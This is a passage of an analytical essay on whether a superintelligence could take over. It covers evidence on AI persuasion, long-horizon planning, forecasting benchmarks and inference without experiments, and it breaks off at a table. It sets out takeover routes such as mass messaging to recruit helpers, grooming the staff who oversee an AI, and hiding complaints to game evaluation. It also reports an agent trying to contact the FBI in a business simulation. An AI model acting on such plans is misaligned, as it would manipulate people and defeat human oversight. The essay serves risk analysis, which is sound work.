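An AI might be able to manipulate someone by threatening to torture simulated copies of him, even if it could not copy him accurately. Heninger and Johnson discuss a scenario in which an AI tells someone that it is simulating many copies of him and will torture them unless he obeys, and he obeys for fear of being one of them. They object that the AI would need copies good enough that he could not know whether he was one. That is right if the threat has to be genuine, but a victim might also obey a false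 threat if he believed it.

### Predicting one person from what he says

An AI could also model a person from their own words. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 a person's interview and survey answers and had it answer other questions as that person would. It matched 72.8 percent of the person's answers to a standard survey of social attitudes. Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent, and participants matched 79.5 percent of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The simulation therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and predicting people as well as their own earlier answers did.

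The simulations were much worse at predicting the choices participants made in games played for real money, such as how much to share with a stranger. Predictions based on the interviews and surveys were no more accurate than those based on basic facts such as age and sex, and the simulations overestimated how calculating people would be.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got more discouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They simulated people using each person's answers to over 500 questions, then tested the simulations in 19 new studies, on matters such as whether the person would share a news story. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulations scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random guessing. The correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only 0.20, so the simulations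 captured very little of what made one person answer differently from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality tests, where a model can keep its average error low by guessing that everyone is fairly typical.

Prediction works better when the choices are simple and researchers have plenty of examples. Centaur is a language model trained on people's behaviour in 160 psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that Centaur predicts people's behaviour better than earlier psychological models, even in some tasks outside its training data. A successor, described in *Cross-Centaur* (2026), predicts a person's choices in one kind of task from their behaviour in another. In one test, people chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. The model's estimates of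 how much each person would lose through poor choices correlated at 0.84 with the actual losses, though they understated how much people differ.

Major life events are much harder to predict. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell et al., 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The best model based on survey answers identified 66 percent of those who did. The paper estimates that even an ideal model would identify between 83 and 99 percent, because conception and pregnancy involve chance. A language model and another advanced method that used government records on millions of people did no better than older statistical methods. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri et al., 2026) used data on American children up to age 9 to predict 484 facts about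 them and their families at age 15. Most were not very predictable, and complex models were usually little better than a very simple one.

These results count heavily against a plan that depends on predicting what a stranger will do years from now. They matter less for an AI that only has to choose its next message. The Dutch contest also gives reason for concern, because a model that used only people's stated intentions about having children beat most of the entries, and an AI can ask the person it is talking to what they intend to do.

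### A message that works on one person in fifty

An AI can often persuade people without predicting what any particular person will do. If a message persuades 2 percent of recipients to do something, sending it to one chosen person has a 98 percent chance of failure. But if the AI sends it to a million people who respond independently, about 20,000 will comply, and the number will almost certainly fall between 19,500 and 20,500. The AI can forecast this total without knowing which people will comply.

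If a message works on 2 percent of people, an AI that needs only one helper has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by sending it to 149 people. Raising the rate to 3 percent would hardly change the odds with a single target, but it would bring in another 10,000 people out of a million.

Chaos in the brain doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't stop advertisers from making money. People could prevent it by telling each other about the messages. If a newspaper printed the message with a warning, the responses would no longer be independent, and the response rate might fall for everyone at once. A million messages would also reach many people who would report them, so the method suits requests that look harmless.

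### How persuasive AI models are

Researchers have measured this kind of shift in large experiments, usually by asking people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI. The results have changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

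In 2026 newer models clearly beat human experts at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

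The AI models also raised more money than professional fundraisers. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to a professional fundraiser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote rather than from insight into the listener. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

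*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, who were asked to sign real petitions under their own names. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents.

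People are also easy to steer when they have little reason to prefer one option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose among five books. If they had chosen at random, 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book, but 61 percent did in the most effective version of the AI conversation.

Manipulative tactics don't reliably persuade people better than ordinary argument does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Telling the model to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency raised the share of its replies on public policy that contained them from 8.8 to 30.3 percent, but didn't make it better at changing people's views on policy. The instruction did help on some questions about money and health. Results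 also differed between India and the other two countries, so a persuader can't assume that what works in one country will work in another.

All these effects were on paid research participants, and the actions required little of them. The effects also fade. In a follow-up with participants 5 to 10 months after the debating experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

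### Whether the gains level off

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on model size, from tests of 19 models on 76,977 people. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. At that rate, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, size made no reliable difference.

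Further training mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. So slow returns to size don't show that persuasion has stopped improving. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments on seven recent models with 19,145 people, and its results suggest that persuasion is still improving. On an immigration question, the models raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment in a similar setting had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

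There are still reasons to expect a limit on persuasion. The 2025 team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and the newer models in the debating experiments moved them by about 14. The issues were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it looks more like steady improvement than a sudden jump. We can't tell from these results where the limit would be for a superintelligence, which might find methods of persuasion that no one has tried.

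Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments, but other findings conflict with this. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic facts about its opponent. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that tailoring advice to people's context changed their decisions, and that they noticed the influence.

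Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. If models can persuade people while knowing almost nothing about them, a limit on predicting individuals gives little protection. The small benefit also doesn't support the idea that a detailed model of someone's mind would make him easy to manipulate. But the 2025 experiments can't rule that idea out, because the models received only a few demographic and political facts and the person's own account of his views.

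### Which kinds of manipulation are plausible

The evidence makes it quite plausible that an AI could shift opinion across a large population, or find a few people willing to do something that seems harmless. Current models can do modest versions of both when people agree to talk to them. Nobody has tested whether they could get people to commit serious crimes. The success rate would surely be much lower, but even at one in 10,000, a million conversations would produce about a hundred helpers. Reaching a million people without alerting anyone would probably be harder than persuading a hundred of them.

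A superintelligence could plausibly manipulate a particular person over months too, though the evidence is less direct. Fraudsters and spies do this without a model of the victim's brain, by watching how he reacts and adjusting. Over many conversations the victim may grow more suspicious or more trusting, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect more trust. In that study, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days, and their feelings of closeness to it depended more on repeated contact than on how much it knew about them. People who work with an AI every day, including the staff who check it, would be most exposed to this risk.

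There is much less support for the idea that an AI could write one message that would reliably make a chosen person act against their strongest interests. Predictions of individuals are weakest for choices in unfamiliar situations, and being asked to help an AI escape would be unfamiliar to almost everyone. Heninger and Johnson suggest looking at the most effective brainwashing that humans have achieved, which would be a useful check, but they had not done it. They guess that the limit on such manipulation is fairly low. This remains a guess because experiments on ten-minute conversations with today's models don't measure the most that any mind could do to another.

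A plan that depends on a series of particular people each responding as predicted, like the one in the tone-of-voice story, is the least plausible kind, because a single unexpected response would make it fail. But an AI that needed help from any five people would almost certainly succeed if it could approach fifty who each had a 50% chance of agreeing.

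## Whether superior intelligence helps with plans that span years

Gaining money, trust and authority could take an AI years, and nobody can foresee in detail what the world will be like by then. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, argue that this uncertainty would take away much of a superintelligence's advantage. They expect AI to overtake people at programming, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build a system far better than today's humans in many fields. But they doubt it could defeat people who had powerful AI of their own.

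### From the forecast horizon to the boardroom

Their argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Real events become harder to predict the further ahead you look, until at some horizon a simple rule of thumb does as well as any other method.
2. Beyond that horizon, extra intelligence hardly improves a forecast.
3. Strategies for companies and countries reach past the horizon, but most engineering does not.
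4. So AI will have a bigger advantage over people in engineering than in strategy.
5. People can use AI engineers without giving them any long-term goals.
6. So people with such helpers could hold their own against an AI that had long-term plans.

An invented example illustrates the first two steps. Suppose that 80 percent of a company's lead over its rivals carries over from each year to the next, and that chance decides the rest. A forecaster who knew exactly how every company stood today could account for 64 percent of the variation between them next year, 11 percent in five years and 1 percent in ten. At ten years, guessing that every company would be average would be almost as accurate.

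The third step depends on what Barak and Edelman mean by "short-term". A bridge has to stand for a century, but designing one counts as short-term work because engineers can test how much load the design will bear before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world would be a long-term goal in the same sense, and would also involve a great many people who are hard to predict.

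Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first, an adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the executive can understand and check. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could check, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen based on an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think that such strategies would rarely work outside chess, because too much happens by chance, and that sensible boards wouldn't trust them blindly.

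This is a good argument against elaborate schemes like the one in the tone-of-voice story, but its last two steps are weaker. An AI with no advantage in strategy could still use its advantage in engineering, and one commenter on the essay suggested that it would make short plans, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak and Edelman reply that people would have equally good AI engineers to defend the networks. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether people could use their AI helpers as effectively as a hostile AI could use its own abilities.

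### What Swedish test scores can tell us

Barak and Edelman cite data from Sweden as evidence that strategy depends less on intelligence. The army there tested the cognitive ability of young men, and economists led by Ernesto Dal Bó later compared the scores of men in different occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
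|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on intelligence tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They acknowledge that intelligence is more than a test score, but they think that fast processing would be AI's main advantage over people and that tests measure it fairly well.

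The figures don't support Barak and Edelman's conclusion. The head of a large firm presumably has to plan further ahead, and for more people, than the head of a small one, so on their account test scores should matter less in large firms. Yet the heads' average score rises from 0.4 to 0.85 as firms get bigger. The heads of large firms also score almost the same as the lawyers.

We might also see an average of 0.85 if intelligence helped at every level. Suppose firms chose their leaders from the most suitable 0.1% of men, and suitability had a correlation of 0.25 with test scores. The chosen men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.84 in test scores, because their suitability would depend mostly on other things. In this simple model, an extra point on the test helps a brilliant man as much as an average one. So a modest average among leaders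 shows that other things matter too, but it doesn't show that the benefits of intelligence run out.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised similar objections on LessWrong, where Barak and Edelman also posted their essay. He wrote that experience matters a great deal for a chief executive, that cognitive ability takes many forms that are only modestly correlated, and that firms don't always choose the best candidate. He called this the weakest part of the essay. Edelman agreed that it might be, and said that good evidence on whether intelligence improves long-term strategy is very hard to find, which was a major reason he was uncertain about the essay's thesis. But he suggested that even if smarter chief executives would do better, an ordinary one might do as well with help from advanced short-term AI.

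On their AI Impacts page, Heninger and Johnson suggest that the Swedish data could also arise because chief executives need charisma or other skills that people may have to trade off against intelligence. They also correct the second step of the argument. As the horizon gets longer, each increase in intelligence helps less, but the skill needed to do as well as possible doesn't necessarily fall, because finding the best rule of thumb for an unpredictable situation can be very difficult. They doubt that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. They think Barak and Edelman's argument shows that the gap in skill may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero.

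### Advantages that fade and advantages that grow

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, objected on LessWrong to Barak and Edelman's use of chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed bounds, as the pinball does on its table, so a forecaster can eventually predict only their long-run averages. Wealth and technology, by contrast, have grown for centuries without settling into a fixed pattern. Physics must eventually limit them, but Kosoy thinks humanity is far from those limits.

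Barak replied that a forecaster can split the future into a trend, which a simple rule captures about as well as a complicated one, and noise, which nobody can predict. This is a reasonable answer for forecasting the size of the world economy, but it is less convincing when the aim is to own more of that economy than anybody else.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one firm grows by about 10 percent a year on average and its rival by 5 percent, while luck typically moves each firm's growth up or down by 20 percentage points. The better firm has a 57 percent chance of outgrowing its rival over one year and an 81 percent chance over 25 years. Over the same period, the typical error in a forecast of either firm's size grows from about 20 percent to a factor of nearly three. The better firm therefore becomes more likely to have outgrown its rival even as the size of each firm becomes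 harder to predict.

In the earlier example, a company's lead faded by a fifth every year, so skill at judging its present position soon became useless, but here each year's gain adds to the last. Whether superior intelligence would help over ten years therefore depends on which of its benefits would last. A clever advertising campaign may be forgotten within months, but money can buy computers, which can earn more money. Scientific knowledge also lasts, though competitors can often copy it.

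The example shows that one side can gain an advantage over many years without forecasting those years accurately. It doesn't show that the more intelligent side always wins. The calculation depends on the better firm keeping its advantage for 25 years, and a rival that noticed it was falling behind might copy the better firm's methods or persuade a government to break that firm up.

### An older version of the dispute

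Monica Anderson in 2010 and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence in 2016 had already argued that unpredictability limits intelligence. Lawrence, reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, compared prediction to machining metal. Machine tools have long been more precise than any human hand, but none is infinitely precise. Similarly, he argued, uncertainty builds up as you look further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps.

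Lawrence accepted that the limit is probably a long way above human intelligence, but he complained that Bostrom hardly mentions uncertainty, which makes a superintelligence sound unerringly confident. He thought a truly intelligent system would recognise when it couldn't predict the outcome and hold back. That is sensible if the system loses nothing by waiting. But it could also take a limited risk, as an investor who can't predict the stock market can invest some of his money and keep the rest in cash while he sees what happens.

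Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may not be near them. The main evidence is a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers answered questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date. The organisers called the best volunteers superforecasters. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for everyone else, and by the end of the second year they scored 0.07.

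The superforecasters also did better on events 300 days away than the other volunteers did on events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, much less work than we would expect if looking three times as far ahead required exponentially more thinking. Sotala concludes that modest improvements in reasoning may bring large improvements in prediction.

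That inference is fair for events within a year but not for events decades away, and the 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* itself reports evidence against extending it that far. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about much else concerning expertise, agreed that long-term political forecasting is practically worthless. They cited research by Philip Tetlock, in which experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of people who just read newspapers. They also asked how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female. It would surely have been very different, but no one can say how.

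In the draft, Sotala nevertheless concluded that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do, and that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The published paper concludes more cautiously that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we can't rule out that it would gain major real-world abilities in a relatively short time. The evidence from the tournament supports the published conclusion much better than the draft's.

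### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people, using superforecasters as the standard, at estimating the probability of events that haven't happened yet. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. In results published in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The models had already overtaken the public participants. They were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would bring them level with the superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

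Another comparison had a similar result. In the summer of 2025, an AI system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were about events over the following weeks and months.

AI forecasters have gone from mediocre to roughly expert within a few years, but these tests are weak evidence about plans that span years. The first human forecasts for ForecastBench date from July 2024, so the October 2025 results couldn't cover forecasts of events more than about 15 months ahead. An AI could match the superforecasters on every question in the test and still predict events in 2040 no better than an ordinary person who follows the news.

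An AI that matched the superforecasters might still not be able to do much better than them. If their remaining errors come mostly from chance, a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better, but if the errors come from information they missed, there may be plenty of room for improvement. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance loses points whether or not it happens.

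### Agents that work for hours and shops that run for a year

To carry out a long plan, an agent has to forecast, remember what it was doing, notice its mistakes and keep going. Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect this to be difficult for AI. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding success, and if the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the system may rarely reach it. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step would finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

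The same arithmetic gives a reason to expect rapid progress. Halving an agent's chance of a fatal mistake at each step doubles the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, and an agent that learns to repair its mistakes can complete even longer ones.

The research group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and most of its tasks involve software. In March 2025 it reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes. The best agent's figure was nearly five hours by November 2025 and passed ten hours early in 2026. The lengths are much shorter at higher success rates. The model that had a 50 percent success rate on 50-minute tasks could reach 80 percent only on 15-minute tasks.

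These tasks resemble engineering more than strategy, since each has a checkable result. Running a simulated business is closer to the long-term planning in dispute. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model sometimes failed badly. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

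A harder version, released in November 2025, runs for a simulated year. By February 2026 the best model was turning $500 into about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, and nothing in the simulation required great foresight. The models lost most of the possible profit on ordinary tasks such as finding cheap suppliers and bargaining with them.

Real customers caused further trouble. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked the model into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. Later that year, newer models with better tools made the business largely profitable. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused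 them.

The failures in these businesses were mostly failures of memory, judgement and firmness, which further training might well correct. The AI executive, for example, was too lenient with customers it was dealing with directly. Chaos did not cause that, so the executive's poor record gives little support to Barak and Edelman. The failures are poor evidence of any limit on a superintelligence, though they are good evidence of what particular models could do when tested.

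### What became of short-term and long-term AI

In 2022 it was natural to think of short-term and long-term AI as separate kinds of machine. Barak and Edelman noted that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and they expected developers to keep training powerful systems for short tasks. Their example was GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text. If it had been optimized to make a whole passage easy to predict, it could have repeated "blah" forever, making a few bad predictions at the start so that the later ones would be perfect. It didn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

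Developers have since trained models to work through long tasks, and the same model can now do both kinds of work. In the year-long version of Vending-Bench, the model has a long-term goal because it is told to make as much money as possible by the end of the year. If it were told to draft an email instead, it would do that and stop. Which kind of work a system does now depends mainly on what people ask it to do and how much freedom they give it.

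Part of Barak and Edelman's argument still holds after this change. A model that pursues a year-long goal because somebody told it to doesn't necessarily have long-term goals of its own. People can also use long-running agents, which would make the human side stronger than Barak and Edelman supposed. However, the fifth step of their argument, that people could rely on AI with no long-term goals, looks weaker.

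Christiano had attacked that step in 2022. He accepted that a story in which a brilliant AI outwits humanity through elaborate strategy is doubtful, and he put the chance of takeover at 10 to 20 percent. But he rejected the conclusion that short-term AI would keep people safe. A business that wants an AI to write good code could judge the code by reading it, or by running it and seeing whether users complain. Running it is usually a better test, but it also rewards an AI that hides the complaints. If the business discovers the trick a month later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid anything that people would discover within a month. In the second case, it would come to care about longer and longer periods, although nobody wanted it to.

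Edelman replied that hiding evidence perfectly would be very difficult and that firms would have strong reasons to act once they noticed the damage. He compared such an AI to a dishonest employee, whose employer suffers much of the harm. He also argued that the essay's central claim would be wrong only if powerful systems developed hidden long-term goals extremely consistently. That condition seems too strict, because if people rely on a few AI models to defend all their important computers, a takeover might require only that those few be untrustworthy.

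Kosoy added that some short-term jobs are hard to specify. A programmer can check whether an attack on a computer works, as Barak pointed out, but it is hard to see how anyone could check that a defence against biological attack had no gaps. If people can't say exactly what they want from their AI helpers, a hostile AI with precise goals would have an advantage even with the same technical skill. But one commenter argued that people might trust a human leader with AI advisers more than they would trust an AI, which would help the human in any contest that depends on allies. Kosoy answered that an AI could work through a human front man, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich.

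### A plan and a policy

Much of the disagreement about long-term planning comes from using "plan" to mean two different things. A fixed plan lists the actions in advance, such as buying one company in March and another in June. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on the results so far, such as buying whichever company looks cheapest at the time.

Suppose that each year for ten years, one of two industries will do well. An agent that has to choose all ten investments at the start can only guess, so it will be right about half the time. Another agent chooses each January, when it has enough evidence to be right 80 percent of the time. At the start, neither agent can predict which industry will do well in the tenth year. If success requires at least seven good years, the fixed plan works 17 percent of the time and choosing each year works 88 percent.

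This is feedback control applied to money and influence, and it explains why resources are so useful to an agent that can't see far ahead. Money, computers and loyal allies are valuable in most possible futures, so an agent can collect them before it knows which one it will face. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post made the related point that a question-answering AI, if asked how to solve a problem, would look for plans that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

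Intelligence can still help a great deal with plans that span years, because each decision is short-term. Sotala reports that Kahneman and Klein gave poker and warfare as examples of very uncertain activities in which skill still improves the average result. Sotala also notes that superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but could predict what would follow from one, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. An AI that understood the consequences of a surprise a day before everyone else could benefit without having predicted it.

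Barak and Edelman could accept all this and reply that people follow policies too. Governments and companies constantly revise their plans, and with AI help they could do it faster. They could also ban AI systems from owning companies or controlling large sums of money. If an AI's policy is to gather resources, such a ban would obstruct it more directly than any attempt to out-think the AI. Patient accumulation also gives people years to notice what is happening, although they may not object if the AI is making them richer.

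Some decisions have to be made before more information arrives. A chip factory takes years to build, so whoever orders one has to guess what demand for chips will be when it opens. An open attack on humanity would be another such decision, and the AI couldn't undo it even with ten years of adapting to events.

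## How much can be worked out without experiments

Some information can be obtained only by experiment. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than we do, because people fail to use most of the information in what they observe. He made this claim most boldly in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but it would be taking Einstein's seriously.

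### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code aimed at an Earth where minds like Einstein's are common. The code spells out a picture of about four million bits, sent at one bit a second over a month and a half. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the fifth picture, physicists understand the senders' universe well enough to predict roughly what they will see. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and people eventually get a foothold in the senders' world by a version of the mail-order route. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a superintelligence would find us just as slow.

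The argument behind the story is about information and simplicity. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. So 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one possibility from a million equally likely ones, and a one-megabyte photograph contains 8 million bits. The argument also uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. It gives a program *n* bits long a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simple theories start with much more weight than complicated ones. If general relativity took 10,000 bits to write down (an invented figure), then 10,000 perfectly informative bits of data could make up for its low starting weight, and the photograph has 800 times as many bits. Nobody could build Solomonoff induction, because it would need infinite computing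 power, but Yudkowsky uses it to argue that the limit on what can be inferred from data is very high.

Yudkowsky is right that a small amount of data can support a big conclusion, but the data have to be relevant to the question. As he notes, a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that frames of a falling apple have this problem. An AI could infer from them that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions and that it speeds up steadily as it falls. After the first 2,000 frames, another one would add almost nothing.

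Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, so one test would be to see whether two apples move together. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

If gravity between the apples were the only force acting on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. If one pixel of the webcam's picture covers a millimetre, that movement is about 750,000 times too small to see. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as this gravity pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured gravity between objects in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kg, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

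General relativity would be harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a fall of one metre. Many other theories would fit the frames equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Explaining the fall by attraction between masses requires something out of view that is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. titotal also tricked readers by using computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

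titotal's case against the AI *confirming* general relativity this way is very strong. The case against its *inventing* the theory is weaker, and the spaceship shows why. Einstein's own starting point was that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, since either would make everything fall alike. An AI that saw two apples fall side by side and knew enough geometry could conceivably arrive at the same idea. But a list of a thousand theories that includes the right one is of little use to somebody who has to build a machine that relies on it.

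A real AI would also have centuries of published measurements, as titotal acknowledges. The LessWrong post *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* makes the best case that an AI could do a lot with them. It argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how something works, so anyone who already knows that can skip the practice. For example, if you forgot tic-tac-toe and somebody told you the rules, you would see at once that the centre is a good first move. AlphaFold 2 needed only existing data to predict protein structures, and the data for designing other tiny machines might already exist too.

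One commenter replied with the example of pinball. No intelligence could play a worn table expertly from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show every dent and weak bumper. But the commenter added that an AI could film a ball rolling over each part of the table a few times instead of playing thousands of games. This seems right, and the post's author mostly agreed. The two sides therefore disagree about how many measurements an AI would need and how long they would take.

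### A week to crack DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their 2025 book that "our best wild guess is that it wouldn't take a week" for a superintelligence to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Timothy B. Lee quotes this in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, and argues that it conflicts with the book's opening chapters.

Those chapters say that engineers grow AI models instead of crafting them, and so can't predict in detail what they will do. The chapters compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks their enormous tails. If evolution ran again, the result would be different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee likes this idea and applies it to living things, which are also grown. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligence would have to test its designs in the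 real world, which is slow and error-prone.

The two passages are in tension but don't contradict each other. The peacock passage is about re-running a history full of accidents. An AI altering a bacterium could study an existing one and change its genes one at a time. It could also choose changes with predictable effects. Companies use bacteria to make insulin even though they can't predict what most changes to a bacterium's DNA would do.

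Still, Lee's comparison can be taken further than he takes it. Researchers can read every number inside an AI model and rerun it from the same starting point as often as they like, yet they can't predict its behaviour in detail. Nobody has that kind of access to a living cell. This suggests that a cell would be harder to predict than an AI model, although the evidence is about human researchers, and a superintelligence might do much better at both tasks.

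The week also leaves hardly any time for tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, which would give it about 190 years of thinking in a week, but cells wouldn't grow any faster. In a week, a fast-growing bacterium can divide about 500 times and human cells in a dish about seven times, while a mouse pregnancy lasts nearly three weeks. So the guess assumes that existing data very nearly contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a wild guess, and it is much more plausible for bacteria than for animals.

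### Fast thinking and slow tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that faster thinking wouldn't speed everything up equally. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the book's supplement, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

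The same sum works for research. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for tests, and an AI makes the thinking *s* times faster and the waiting *r* times shorter, then

speed-up = 1/[(1 − *w*)/*s* + *w*/*r*].

If a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting, infinitely fast thought would only double its speed, because the five years of waiting would remain. Finishing any sooner would require shortening the wait.

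| What the AI changes | Years of thinking | Years of waiting | Speed-up |
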